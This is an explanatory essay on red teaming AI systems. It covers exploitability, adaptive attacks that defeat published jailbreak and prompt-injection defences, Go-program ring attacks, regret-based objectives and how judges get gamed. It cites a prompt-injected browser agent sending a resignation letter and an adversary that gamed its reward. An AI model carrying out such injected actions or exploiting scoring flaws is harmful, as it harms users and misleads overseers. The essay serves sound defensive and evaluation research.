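Nobody can compute the worst harm exactly for a large system. Even one version of two-player poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues estimate exploitability by freezing one player and training a new opponent to beat it, which turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In two small games where they could compute the exact answer, the trained opponents found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true exploitability.

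Searching for attacks gives a lower bound on how exploitable a defence is, because the worst attack may do more harm than any the search finds. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap the defence's obscurity to the attacker used in the test. A defence can score well because it has few weaknesses or because the attacker cannot find the ones it has. One image defence kept 75% accuracy in a standardised version of its original test but 0% under a better search. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would detect a failure if there were one, which is often easier to answer than whether the model has any failures.

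The attacker's design affects how much exploitability it finds. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained attacker with an older method based on a hand-written rule of thumb. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% of the true exploitability and the older method 65%. The older method did better against a player who always calls, finding 99% compared with the trained attacker's 69%, because its rule assumes that the opponent will always call.

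A search can also fail because the attacker gets no useful feedback. Timbers and colleagues could exploit a chess program early in its training but not later. They suspect the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. An attacker on a language model has the same problem if its judge returns only 0 or 1 and every early attempt earns 0.

In Go, one attacker reliably beat a strong program, but only under the scoring rule that most computer versions of the game use. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones at the end and given the win to the program, so the judge's verdict J recorded a failure that people would not have considered one.

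Even a perfect search can return a useless lower bound if it optimises the wrong objective. If the museum uses its word-matching program to reward a new attacker against the guide that never prints "heron", every message scores 0. The museum learns only that the worst harm is at least zero, even though the guide still gives the password away in clues.

The test attacker also has to be one the defender hasn't trained against. Otherwise the results can be badly misleading, as they were for the FGSM-trained image classifier. Wen and colleagues found that MAGIC's trained attacker was much more successful than an untrained one against a range of ordinary models. Against MAGIC's own defender, it lost most of this advantage and sometimes did slightly worse than the untrained one. Paulus and colleagues propose reusing AdvGame's attacker as a stress-testing tool. That makes sense for testing other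 models, but AdvGame's own defender has already learned to resist this attacker and did much less well against GCG.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, both players want to win, so an attacker that maximises its win rate has the right objective, apart from quirks of scoring. This makes it possible to study the problem of search separately from the problem of objectives. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring of stones whose safety it misjudges. Amateurs can beat this attacker easily.

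KataGo's developer had already added hand-written positions based on the ring attack to the program's training as a defence. Tseng and colleagues tried a second defence, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. They also trained a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original network design caused the weakness.

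They then trained new attackers against each frozen program. The table gives the attackers' win rates and how much the defending program searched before each move. At 64 search steps, KataGo is already superhuman.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | A new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
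| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, last in the training series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker still beat it, using less than 5% of the defence's computation. To a human player, the new ring attacks look like minor variations on the old one and are no harder to stop, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next.

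A developer who had only the separately trained attacker might have wrongly concluded from the 4% figure that more search solved the problem. The last attacker in the training series, which had a different history and more training, won 42% of games against a defender that searched sixteen times as much.

Tseng and colleagues also report how much computation each attack took, which exploitability does not measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess player with one obscure weakness is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns, since the right opponent beats both every time. The difference is how much effort it takes to find the weakness. By that measure, the Go defences helped somewhat, because successful attacks required more computation.

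### Published defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using stored attacks or general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence and allowed it plenty of computation. They used reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and gradient methods, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences.

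Against the two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trains an agent on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% for stored attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Of four filters that screen for attacks, three let through more than 90% of them and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence relies on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% of the time with full information.

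Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they were not exploiting scoring errors, so judge error probably explains little of the increase. Some of the tests may still overstate what a real attacker could do. For example, the search received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. Even so, the original tests had missed most of the failures.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human contestants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares a crowd's best efforts with a single method, but the search alone would still have missed nearly a third of the failures. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test can never prove it robust.

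Testers have begun to account for attackers that adapt to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers that know which defence they face, and identifies the one defence for which its budget did not allow this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends supplementing held-out attacks with new ones adapted to the defence, to check whether the defence has created other weaknesses.

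The most capable models are much harder to break than the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but an update can make a model easier to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a success rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5. The rate rose to 8.19% at the next minor update. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that only disguised their requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer relying on them would have seen almost no risk in any version.

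### Training against a population

A defender trained against only one attacker may be easy for another to exploit. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained defenders against many opponents in two simple simulated environments. New attackers needed more training to beat these defenders, and robustness correlated with the number of opponents in the population.

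Ma and colleagues apply this idea to language models in what they call the Red Teaming Game. Their method keeps a growing population on each side:

1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Have every attacker hold conversations with every defender, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of models for each side, aiming for an approximate Nash equilibrium.
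4. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, add both to the populations, and return to step 2.

Over 15 iterations, exploitability in the game-theoretic sense fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The payoffs come from a toxicity model and are zero-sum by construction. Exploitability measures only how much either side could gain by switching to a different mixture of the models it already has, so an attack that no model in the population uses cannot affect the result, however harmful it is.

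Direct contests between models give better evidence that populations help. The toxicity model scores harmful conversations above zero and safe ones below. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against an attacker from the population, so the first score made it look safe when it wasn't. A defender from the population averaged −6.90 against an attacker that had trained alone.

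These scores still depend on the toxicity model. When Ma and colleagues asked three chatbots for news headlines about a politician, their toxicity model rated all three replies harmful, one of them highly so, while a widely used commercial detector flagged none. If the detector was right, an attacker could earn a high score by asking for harmless political headlines, and the defender would lower its measured exploitability by refusing to write them, without making anyone safer.

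### When repeated testing closes every flaw

Instead of estimating how exploitable a defence is at one moment, a developer might keep testing and repairing until no flaws remain. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this succeeds. Suppose a system has N flaws and testing proceeds in rounds. They make three assumptions:

- In every round, each flaw that is still open has at least a probability ε of discovery, whatever has happened before.
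- The developer repairs every discovered flaw before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

A given flaw then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that any flaw survives is no more than the sum of these probabilities, N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. The developer therefore closes all the flaws eventually, and does so in at most N/ε rounds on average. To be sure with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

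ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 flaws and ε = 0.01, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence. The bound on the average, N/ε, is 100,000 rounds, which is far too pessimistic. A tighter bound from the same proof gives about 787.

The first assumption is stronger than it looks. If 1,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of discovery per round, testers must find an average of ten flaws in the first round. Testers who try one flaw at random per round would need about 7,500 rounds on average to find them all.

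Discovery also requires the attacker to try the attack and the judge to recognise the failure. The museum's word-matching program never flags clues, so the flaw behind attack 3 has ε = 0. The guarantee then fails, and the flaw stays open however long the museum tests.

The attacker's other rewards can make it extremely unlikely to find a failure, even one the judge would flag. For example, AdvGame's drift penalty can make an attack about 22,000 times rarer than an equally natural alternative. If the penalty cut ε from 0.01 to about 0.00000045, the number of rounds would rise from 991 to about 22 million.

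Majumdar and Chavan show that a flaw is certain to close eventually, even if its probability of discovery has no fixed minimum, as long as the probabilities for all rounds add up to infinity. For example, if the probability in round t is 1/t, starting from round 2, the flaw is still open after round n with probability 1/n. If the probability is instead 1/t², the sum is finite and the flaw has a 50% chance of never closing. An attacker that gradually settles on one trick could leave other flaws open for this reason.

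A second method of discovery can find flaws that the first misses. Suppose the museum gives one round in twenty to human testers, who have a 20% chance of noticing the clues. The overall chance of discovery is then 1% per round, which is enough for the 991-round guarantee if every other flaw is at least as likely to be found. Reports from real users can also help, but only after the harm has happened.

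Testing takes far fewer rounds when repairs generalise. Suppose the 1,000 flaws fall into ten families of 100, and fixing any member fixes its whole family. Testers who try one flaw at random per round would then need about 29 rounds on average to fix them all, instead of about 7,500. But repairs can't be relied on to generalise, since KataGo learned to stop particular ring attacks but not the whole family.

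Repairs may also not last. The rise in successful attacks after Fable 5's minor update may have come from new flaws or from old ones reopening. Either way, earlier test results no longer applied. Majumdar and Chavan recommend retesting every past attack after each update, along with harmless requests that the system should still answer. If a model chooses its words at random, one failed attack is not enough to show that a repair has held. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts without a success.

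### Attack surfaces that grow

When a model gains new abilities, it can be attacked in new ways. For instance, a model that can read longer conversations is open to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan extend their result to a set of possible attacks that keeps growing. If each attack has some fixed chance of being discovered in each round once it becomes possible, and repairs work and last, the developer will eventually block each one.

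A defence can eventually close every attack without ever reducing the worst harm an attacker can do. Suppose a museum's visitors have an endless list of equally harmful attacks available from the start, and the museum closes one per round, in order. Attack number 500 is closed from round 500 onwards, and every other attack is also closed eventually. But infinitely many attacks remain open in every round, so the worst harm never falls.

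A developer does better if it limits the length of the conversations the system accepts. Any fixed limit leaves finitely many possible attacks, and Majumdar and Chavan show that the developer will close them all in finite time. If the developer raises the limit before then, it starts again with a larger set.

### Deterring the attacker

A flaw does no harm if no attacker thinks it is worth looking for. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game in which the defender first pays for a rate of discovery, m, and a rate of repair after a successful attack, μ. The attacker observes both rates and then chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching for a flaw. Each unit of effort costs the attacker c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the flaw. A successful attack is worth v per unit of time until the defender completes the repair.

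The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m) and can then use it for an average time of 1/μ. Its expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first small amount of effort brings a return of vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c per unit. Further effort brings less, so the attacker stays away if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

The defender can therefore deter attacks by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, v is 4 and the other quantities are 1. The attacker then searches and succeeds half the time. Raising m to 4 would deter it, as would raising both m and μ to 2.

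Deterrence may cost more than it saves. In the same example, the defender loses 8 per unit of time during a successful attack. Deterrence is worthwhile only if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1 or an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25. If they cost 1.5 and 2, the defender does best to buy a little of each. The attacker then succeeds a third of the time, and the average time under attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to data on real attacks.

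The deterrence condition depends on what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, while the harm from the attack affects only how much the defender is willing to spend. A developer that misjudges the attacker's aims can therefore underinvest in protection. If it raises m and μ to 2 because it thinks v is 4, but v is 9, the attacker will search and succeed a third of the time.

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the defender always has some chance of finding the flaw first. But m is zero for a flaw that the surrogate never rewards and no other testing method can find. An attacker who makes even the smallest effort will then eventually find the flaw first, and no finite repair speed can deter them.

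## What a well-posed red-team objective requires

More searching cannot make up for a badly chosen score, because a flaw that earns the training attacker nothing can stay open however long the search runs. A sound objective for automated red teaming has to meet six requirements:

- A high score implies real harm.
- The attack keeps the intent of the request it tests.
- Failures that no defender could avoid earn nothing.
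- The search keeps some chance of finding every kind of serious failure.
- The score weights severity, either by what real attackers want or by the worst harm they could do.
- The final measurement uses a judge that nobody trained against.

The published objectives compared below each miss at least one of these, and some of the requirements conflict.

### A high score implies real harm

An attacker that searches hard finds whatever scores highest, so scoring mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. For this reason, Robey and colleagues wanted attackers to maximise a lower bound on the error. The museum's word-matching program fails this requirement when it gives full marks to a remark about the heron in the pond.

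Developers can meet this requirement most easily for agents that browse or use tools, because they can check what the agent did. OpenAI trained an attacker to make its Atlas browser agent take real-world actions such as sending emails and making bank transactions. In one attack the attacker found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming only got an agent to output a particular string or make a single unintended tool call.

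GPT-Red is trained in a similar way. The Hacker News (2026) lists sample attacks meant to make fraudulent payments, steal cloud credentials and disable two-factor authentication. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes a test on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, in which GPT-Red changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

An outcome check is only as good as the condition it tests. If the condition is that the agent emails the attacker, a blank email passes just as one containing someone's tax documents does. The Atlas attacker also practises on a simulator, so its successes are evidence of real harm only if the simulator behaves like the product. When the harm is dangerous advice, there is usually no outcome for a program to check. Developers then use rubrics that estimate how much a reply would help, such as StrongREJECT or the one that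 GPT-Red's developers use for jailbreaks.

The main objection to a strict score is that the attacker may learn nothing from it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attacker makes eight attempts per update. Fewer than one update in a thousand will contain a success, and the rest won't show the attacker how to improve. A developer can award partial credit for progress, as long as it always totals less than the score for a real failure. The museum might give up to 0.4 for hints about the bird and 1 for a leak, then count only the leaks in its report.

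### The attack keeps the intent of the request

Most attackers rewrite a seed request, and they can earn easy rewards by changing its meaning. *CHASE* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender in a loop, uses the term "intent drift" for cases where the attacker removes the harmful content and gets a reply that is not a refusal. For example, an attacker told to extract the museum password might ask how tall herons grow, and a judge that looks only for refusals would count the answer as a success.

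*Learning to Attack and Defend*, published by Microsoft researchers in June 2026, builds a check on intent into the reward. A language model, GPT-4.1, rates the defender's reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the original request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

a × (c + d) / 200,

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the attacker changes the subject and draws a reply with intent 0, harm 8 and detail 9. Adding the three ratings would give 17 out of 30, so the attacker would profit from the change. The product gives 0. A separate reward rates the attacker's own prompt in the same way, multiplying its faithfulness to the request by the sum of two other ratings.

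The formula multiplies by the intent rating but adds the harm and detail ratings, so a high detail rating can make up for a lack of harm. A relevant, detailed and harmless reply earns 10 × (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5, the same as a relevant, very harmful reply with no detail. Multiplying all three ratings would give 0 in both cases. With the published formula, only a score above 0.5 guarantees a harm rating above 0. The threshold for ending a conversation early as a success is much safer, because a score above 0.9 requires a harm rating of at least 9.

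The strongest trained attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could send several messages, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 91.0% of HarmBench requests, up from 60.0% before training. Against three models it had not trained against, it succeeded on 82.0% to 88.5% of the same requests. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a defender that trained alongside attackers of two sizes. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online.

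| Test | Before training | With 7B attacker | With 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but one that refused more harmless requests. These results do not show how much the multiplication helped, because the researchers removed several parts of their pipeline one at a time but never replaced the product with a sum. Their comparison with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam is also unreliable, because they copied those systems' figures from Paulus and colleagues. The two groups' tests differ enough that the untrained model answers 95.6% of benign XSTest prompts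 in one and 82.4% in the other.

Checking intent can also reject effective attacks, because a well-disguised request looks much like a change of subject. A judge that reads only the attacker's prompt may discard the most dangerous attacks. Comparing the defender's reply with the original request avoids this, because a reply that contains the password fulfils the request however innocent the question looked. Sometimes an attack that drifts from the original request uncovers a different real failure, such as a guide that insults a child. The developer should keep that attack but record it under the harm it caused.

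### Unavoidable failures earn nothing

Suppose the museum scores the guide from −1, when the hunt is spoiled, to +1, when the guide is helpful and keeps the secret. Prompt 1 comes from a visitor who has just read the password aloud to the whole class, so the score is −1 whatever the guide replies. Prompt 2 asks for a riddle about a bird. A riddle about any bird other than the password would score +1, but the guide gives the password away in three out of four replies, so its average score is −0.5.

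| | Best possible score | Actual score | Zero-sum attacker's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A zero-sum attacker picks prompt 1, from which the guide can learn nothing. Regret is the best possible score minus the actual score, so an attacker that maximises regret picks prompt 2, where training could raise the score by 1.5. Exploitability also excludes unavoidable harm, but it subtracts the same amount from every attack, whereas regret subtracts a different amount for each prompt. Exploitability therefore never changes which attack is worst.

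Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to train agents on mazes and simulated robots. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The developer wants to train the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist each receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of that. If the adversary walls off the exit, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. When faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist solves easy mazes quickly. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

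An adversary that only minimised the agent's score tended to build mazes with no solution. Agents trained against it solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved a harder maze. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the labyrinth in 40% of trials and the harder maze in 18%, while agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

PAIRED's players have exactly opposed interests over regret, but not over the protagonist's score. Dennis and colleagues use this to prove that at a Nash equilibrium the protagonist minimises its largest possible regret, provided the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response. The proof treats those two as one player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum. Dennis and colleagues also prove that when every success scores well above every failure, minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible,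 if such a policy exists.

Regret can also expose failures that are rare in training. Suppose one training prompt in a thousand asks for a riddle. A guide that leaks the password in every riddle but scores +1 on everything else averages 0.998 out of a possible 1, so ordinary training may not fix the leak. An attacker that maximises regret would keep asking for riddles until the guide improved. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this for agents that can fully observe their situation. If such an agent's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, it loses at most ε under any mix of situations. The proof assumes a reliable reward in the rare cases, which a judge that has seldom seen similar cases may not be able to provide.

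One objection to regret is that it omits harm the model could not have avoided. The guide could do nothing about prompt 1, but the museum could change the password. Whether a failure is avoidable depends on which remedies the developer considers, and retraining the model is only one of them. A developer that trains on regret should therefore record the omitted harm separately.

For chatbots, rewarding the attacker for the defender's regret (the best possible score minus the actual score) often has the same effect as rewarding it for a low defender score. If the best possible score is +1 on every prompt, regret is 1 minus the actual score, so both rewards rank the prompts in the same order. The choice matters when the best possible score varies, as it does for an agent that can no longer stop without causing damage. The evidence for using regret still comes mostly from mazes and robots, and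 published pipelines for language models don't seem to reward their attackers this way.

### Estimating the best possible score

A developer could copy PAIRED by sending each prompt to a second model, perhaps a stronger or slower one, and comparing the scores. If the second model is too weak, the comparison misses failures. For example, when neither model can write a safe riddle, prompt 2 appears to have no regret.

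Judge errors cause the opposite mistake. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. Suppose the museum does this with twenty replies from a copy of the guide, and its judge wrongly gives +1 to one harmful reply in ten. On prompt 1, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty replies is wrongly given +1. The estimated regret then averages about 1.56 on prompt 1 and 1.35 on prompt 2, so the attacker returns to the hopeless prompt. A person checking the top-scoring reply would catch most of these errors.

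The adversary can also cheat by treating the two agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the adversary could change the resistance of a joint during an episode. The adversary seemed to work out which agent it was facing, and made the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the protagonist. The researchers did not establish how it told them apart. A red-team attacker that holds a conversation could do something similar if it recognised the two models by their style. The developer could prevent this by making the attacker write all its messages in advance and sending both models the same ones.

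Training a second agent takes a lot of compute, so later methods estimate regret from the first agent's own record. One such method, Prioritized Level Replay, stores past environments and replays those with the highest estimated potential for learning (*PACE*, 2026). In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation tasks. Neither reliably picked out the tasks that the agent could solve only sometimes, and one tended to favour tasks that the agent already solved. True regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it, so the problem was with the estimates.

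Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and choosing tasks this way worked better than the existing methods in four sets of environments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose, but in red teaming they differ when the defender always fails. Prompt 2 has a learnability of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the guide leaked the password every time, this would fall to zero, although the failure would be worse and just as avoidable.

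For many prompts the developer already knows a good reply. The best possible score is at least the score of a plain refusal on a harmful request, or of a stored correct answer on a benign one. These minimums take little compute to obtain and don't require a second model, which the attacker could collude with.

The meaning of "regret" varies between papers. *Robust Critics* (2026) uses the word for the gap between a reward and the lowest reward among several guesses about a partner's intent. That gap doesn't measure whether a better result was possible.

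AdvGame has the data for a rough estimate but uses it differently. Its defender writes two replies to each prompt, and Paulus and colleagues judge the attacker by the better one, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. On prompt 2, the better of two replies keeps the secret 44% of the time, compared with 25% for a single reply. On prompt 1, a second reply changes nothing. Judging by the better reply therefore shifts the attacker's incentive toward unavoidable failures.

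### When the largest regret cannot be reduced

Even when regret is computed exactly, an attacker that maximises it can stay on prompts that teach the defender nothing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. One has its goal on the left and the other on the right. The correct turn scores +1 and the wrong turn −1. If the two mazes are equally common, the agent averages 0 at best, while an agent that knows which maze it is in scores 1, so the regret is 1. Ordinary mazes score 0.9 when solved and 0 otherwise, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret eventually builds only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

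Chatbots face the same problem when two people send the same words for different reasons, as with the question about pond birds. Whenever the guide guesses the reason wrong, a judge that knows the seed will count the failure as avoidable. The judge should instead compare the real defender with the best possible defender given the same information.

Beukman and colleagues address this problem by solving the regret game, fixing the agent's behaviour in the situations it has met, and then playing again with the remaining mazes. Each new round can lower the worst regret among those mazes but never raise it. In their experiments, the refined method kept improving where ordinary regret training stalled. Running the method to completion would require including every maze, which they consider infeasible in practice.

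### Every kind of serious failure stays within reach

Majumdar and Chavan showed that repeated testing closes a flaw only if the chance of finding it does not shrink too fast. Rewarding each attack on its own tends to break this condition, because the attacker settles on whatever works. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the trained attacker put almost all its requests inside the same kind of story. The researchers think this may explain why the defender remained weak against DAN.

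The researchers tried two ways to make the attacks more varied. A bonus for less predictable wording made them slightly more varied but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacks still relied on a narrow set of strategies. A method that balanced the attacker's updates to keep its word choices from narrowing changed neither variety nor success much. The researchers conclude that the reward has to favour new strategies, since the attacker can easily change its wording without changing its strategy. They also suggest giving the attacker several different sets of instructions and adding jailbreaks from outside the system.

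A developer that wants to find flaws learns more from an attacker that succeeds 73% of the time in five ways than from one that succeeds 84% of the time in one. The lower success rate is therefore a weak argument against asking for variety, though it is the usual one. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can list every kind of failure, so nobody can confirm that each has some chance of being found. A single attacker probably cannot give every kind that chance. A testing programme comes closer if it reserves part of its budget for human testers and for attackers with different training and judges.

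### The score weights severity

A plain success rate counts a leak to one child the same as a leak to a class of thirty. The developer can correct this by weighting the rewards, but the training method may cancel the weights. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compares several attempts at the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a weight shared by every attempt in the group cancels out.

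Suppose the museum rewards a successful attack A with 6 and a successful attack C with 1, according to how many children each affects, and trains on them as separate requests. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its reward is 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average for either attack, so normalizing rewards within each group removes the sixfold difference. The museum could restore it by applying the weights after normalization, or by drawing requests for A six times as often as requests for C.

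The developer also has to decide whose view of severity to use. Weighting attacks by real attackers' aims directs effort to the attacks that will occur, but it can backfire when the estimate of those aims is wrong, as it did when the museum slightly misjudged the teenager's values. The developer can avoid guessing at motives by weighting attacks by worst-case harm, but may then use the whole budget on an attack that nobody would attempt. Estimating aims therefore suits frequent, minor misuse better than rare catastrophes.

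### The final judge is independent of training

Training teaches both the attacker and the defender to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the training judge is a poor choice for the final test. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) nevertheless uses the classifier that supplied its attacker's reward as one of its two final judges. Paulus and colleagues trained with open models as judges and tested with GPT-4o. *Learning to Attack and Defend* used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training and HarmBench's classifier to measure its attackers.

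A different judge may still make the same mistakes, particularly if both are language models that learned from similar text. It may also be less accurate than the one it replaces. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the developer still needs people to check a sample of replies. A held-out judge also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one this judge rates best, it has in effect trained against the judge, even though no weights were updated using its ratings.

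### Comparing the objectives

The table compares six objectives with the requirements. The margin entries refer to the image attacks of Robey and colleagues, and the zero-sum score entries refer to an attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Objective | High score implies harm | Keeps intent | Ignores unavoidable failures | Keeps every kind of failure in reach | Weights severity | Independent final judge |
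|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum score | Only if the defender loses reward for harm alone | Needs a separate check | No | No | Only if the defender's reward does | Depends on the test |
| AdvGame's swapped reward | Partly: gibberish earns nothing | Yes, by a separate check | No | Barely, through the drift penalty | Only among attacks on one request | Yes |
| Margin | Yes, if positive | Yes, by limiting changes to the image | No | Partly: it tries every wrong label | No | Not needed, since the labels are known |
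| Regret | Only if the underlying score measures harm | Needs a separate check | Yes, if the best score is right | No | Only if the underlying score does | Depends on the test |
| Multiplicative score | Only above 0.5 | Yes | No | No | Partly, and GRPO weakens it | Yes |
| Checked outcome | Yes, if the outcome is itself harmful | Yes, since the goal is fixed | Partly, by rejecting invalid attacks | Only for listed goals | Only with added weights | Less important, since a program can check |

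A developer can combine several of these. For a browser agent, the developer might check outcomes, weight them by the damage done, and subtract the damage that even a careful agent would have caused. None of the six does much to ensure that the search can find every kind of failure, so the developer has to organise the search to do that.

### Where the requirements conflict

A strict judge gives few false alarms but misses more of the unusual failures. Suppose 10,000 attacks on the guide include 100 real leaks. A strict judge finds 40 and flags no harmless replies. A lenient one finds 90 but also flags 5% of the harmless replies, which adds 495 false alarms. If the lenient judge supplies the attacker's reward, most of that reward comes from harmless replies, and training will make this worse. If it only selects replies for people to read, the museum reads 585 replies and learns of 90 leaks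 instead of 40. A developer can therefore use the strict judge to reward the attacker and the lenient one to look for failures, if it has enough people to read the flagged replies.

Checked outcomes also trade coverage for precision. They are precise because someone has written down the goal in advance, so they miss harms that nobody thought to write down. Adding a general judge would cover more harms but bring back the judge's errors.

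The goal of ignoring unavoidable failures can conflict with the goal of giving severe failures more weight. Suppose attack X spoils the hunt for six children, and even the best guide could have prevented this for only one of them. Attack Y spoils it for two, and a better guide would have prevented this for both. X has a regret of 1 and Y has a regret of 2, so Y is the better attack to train on. But the museum needs to know about X before it decides whether to open the hunt.
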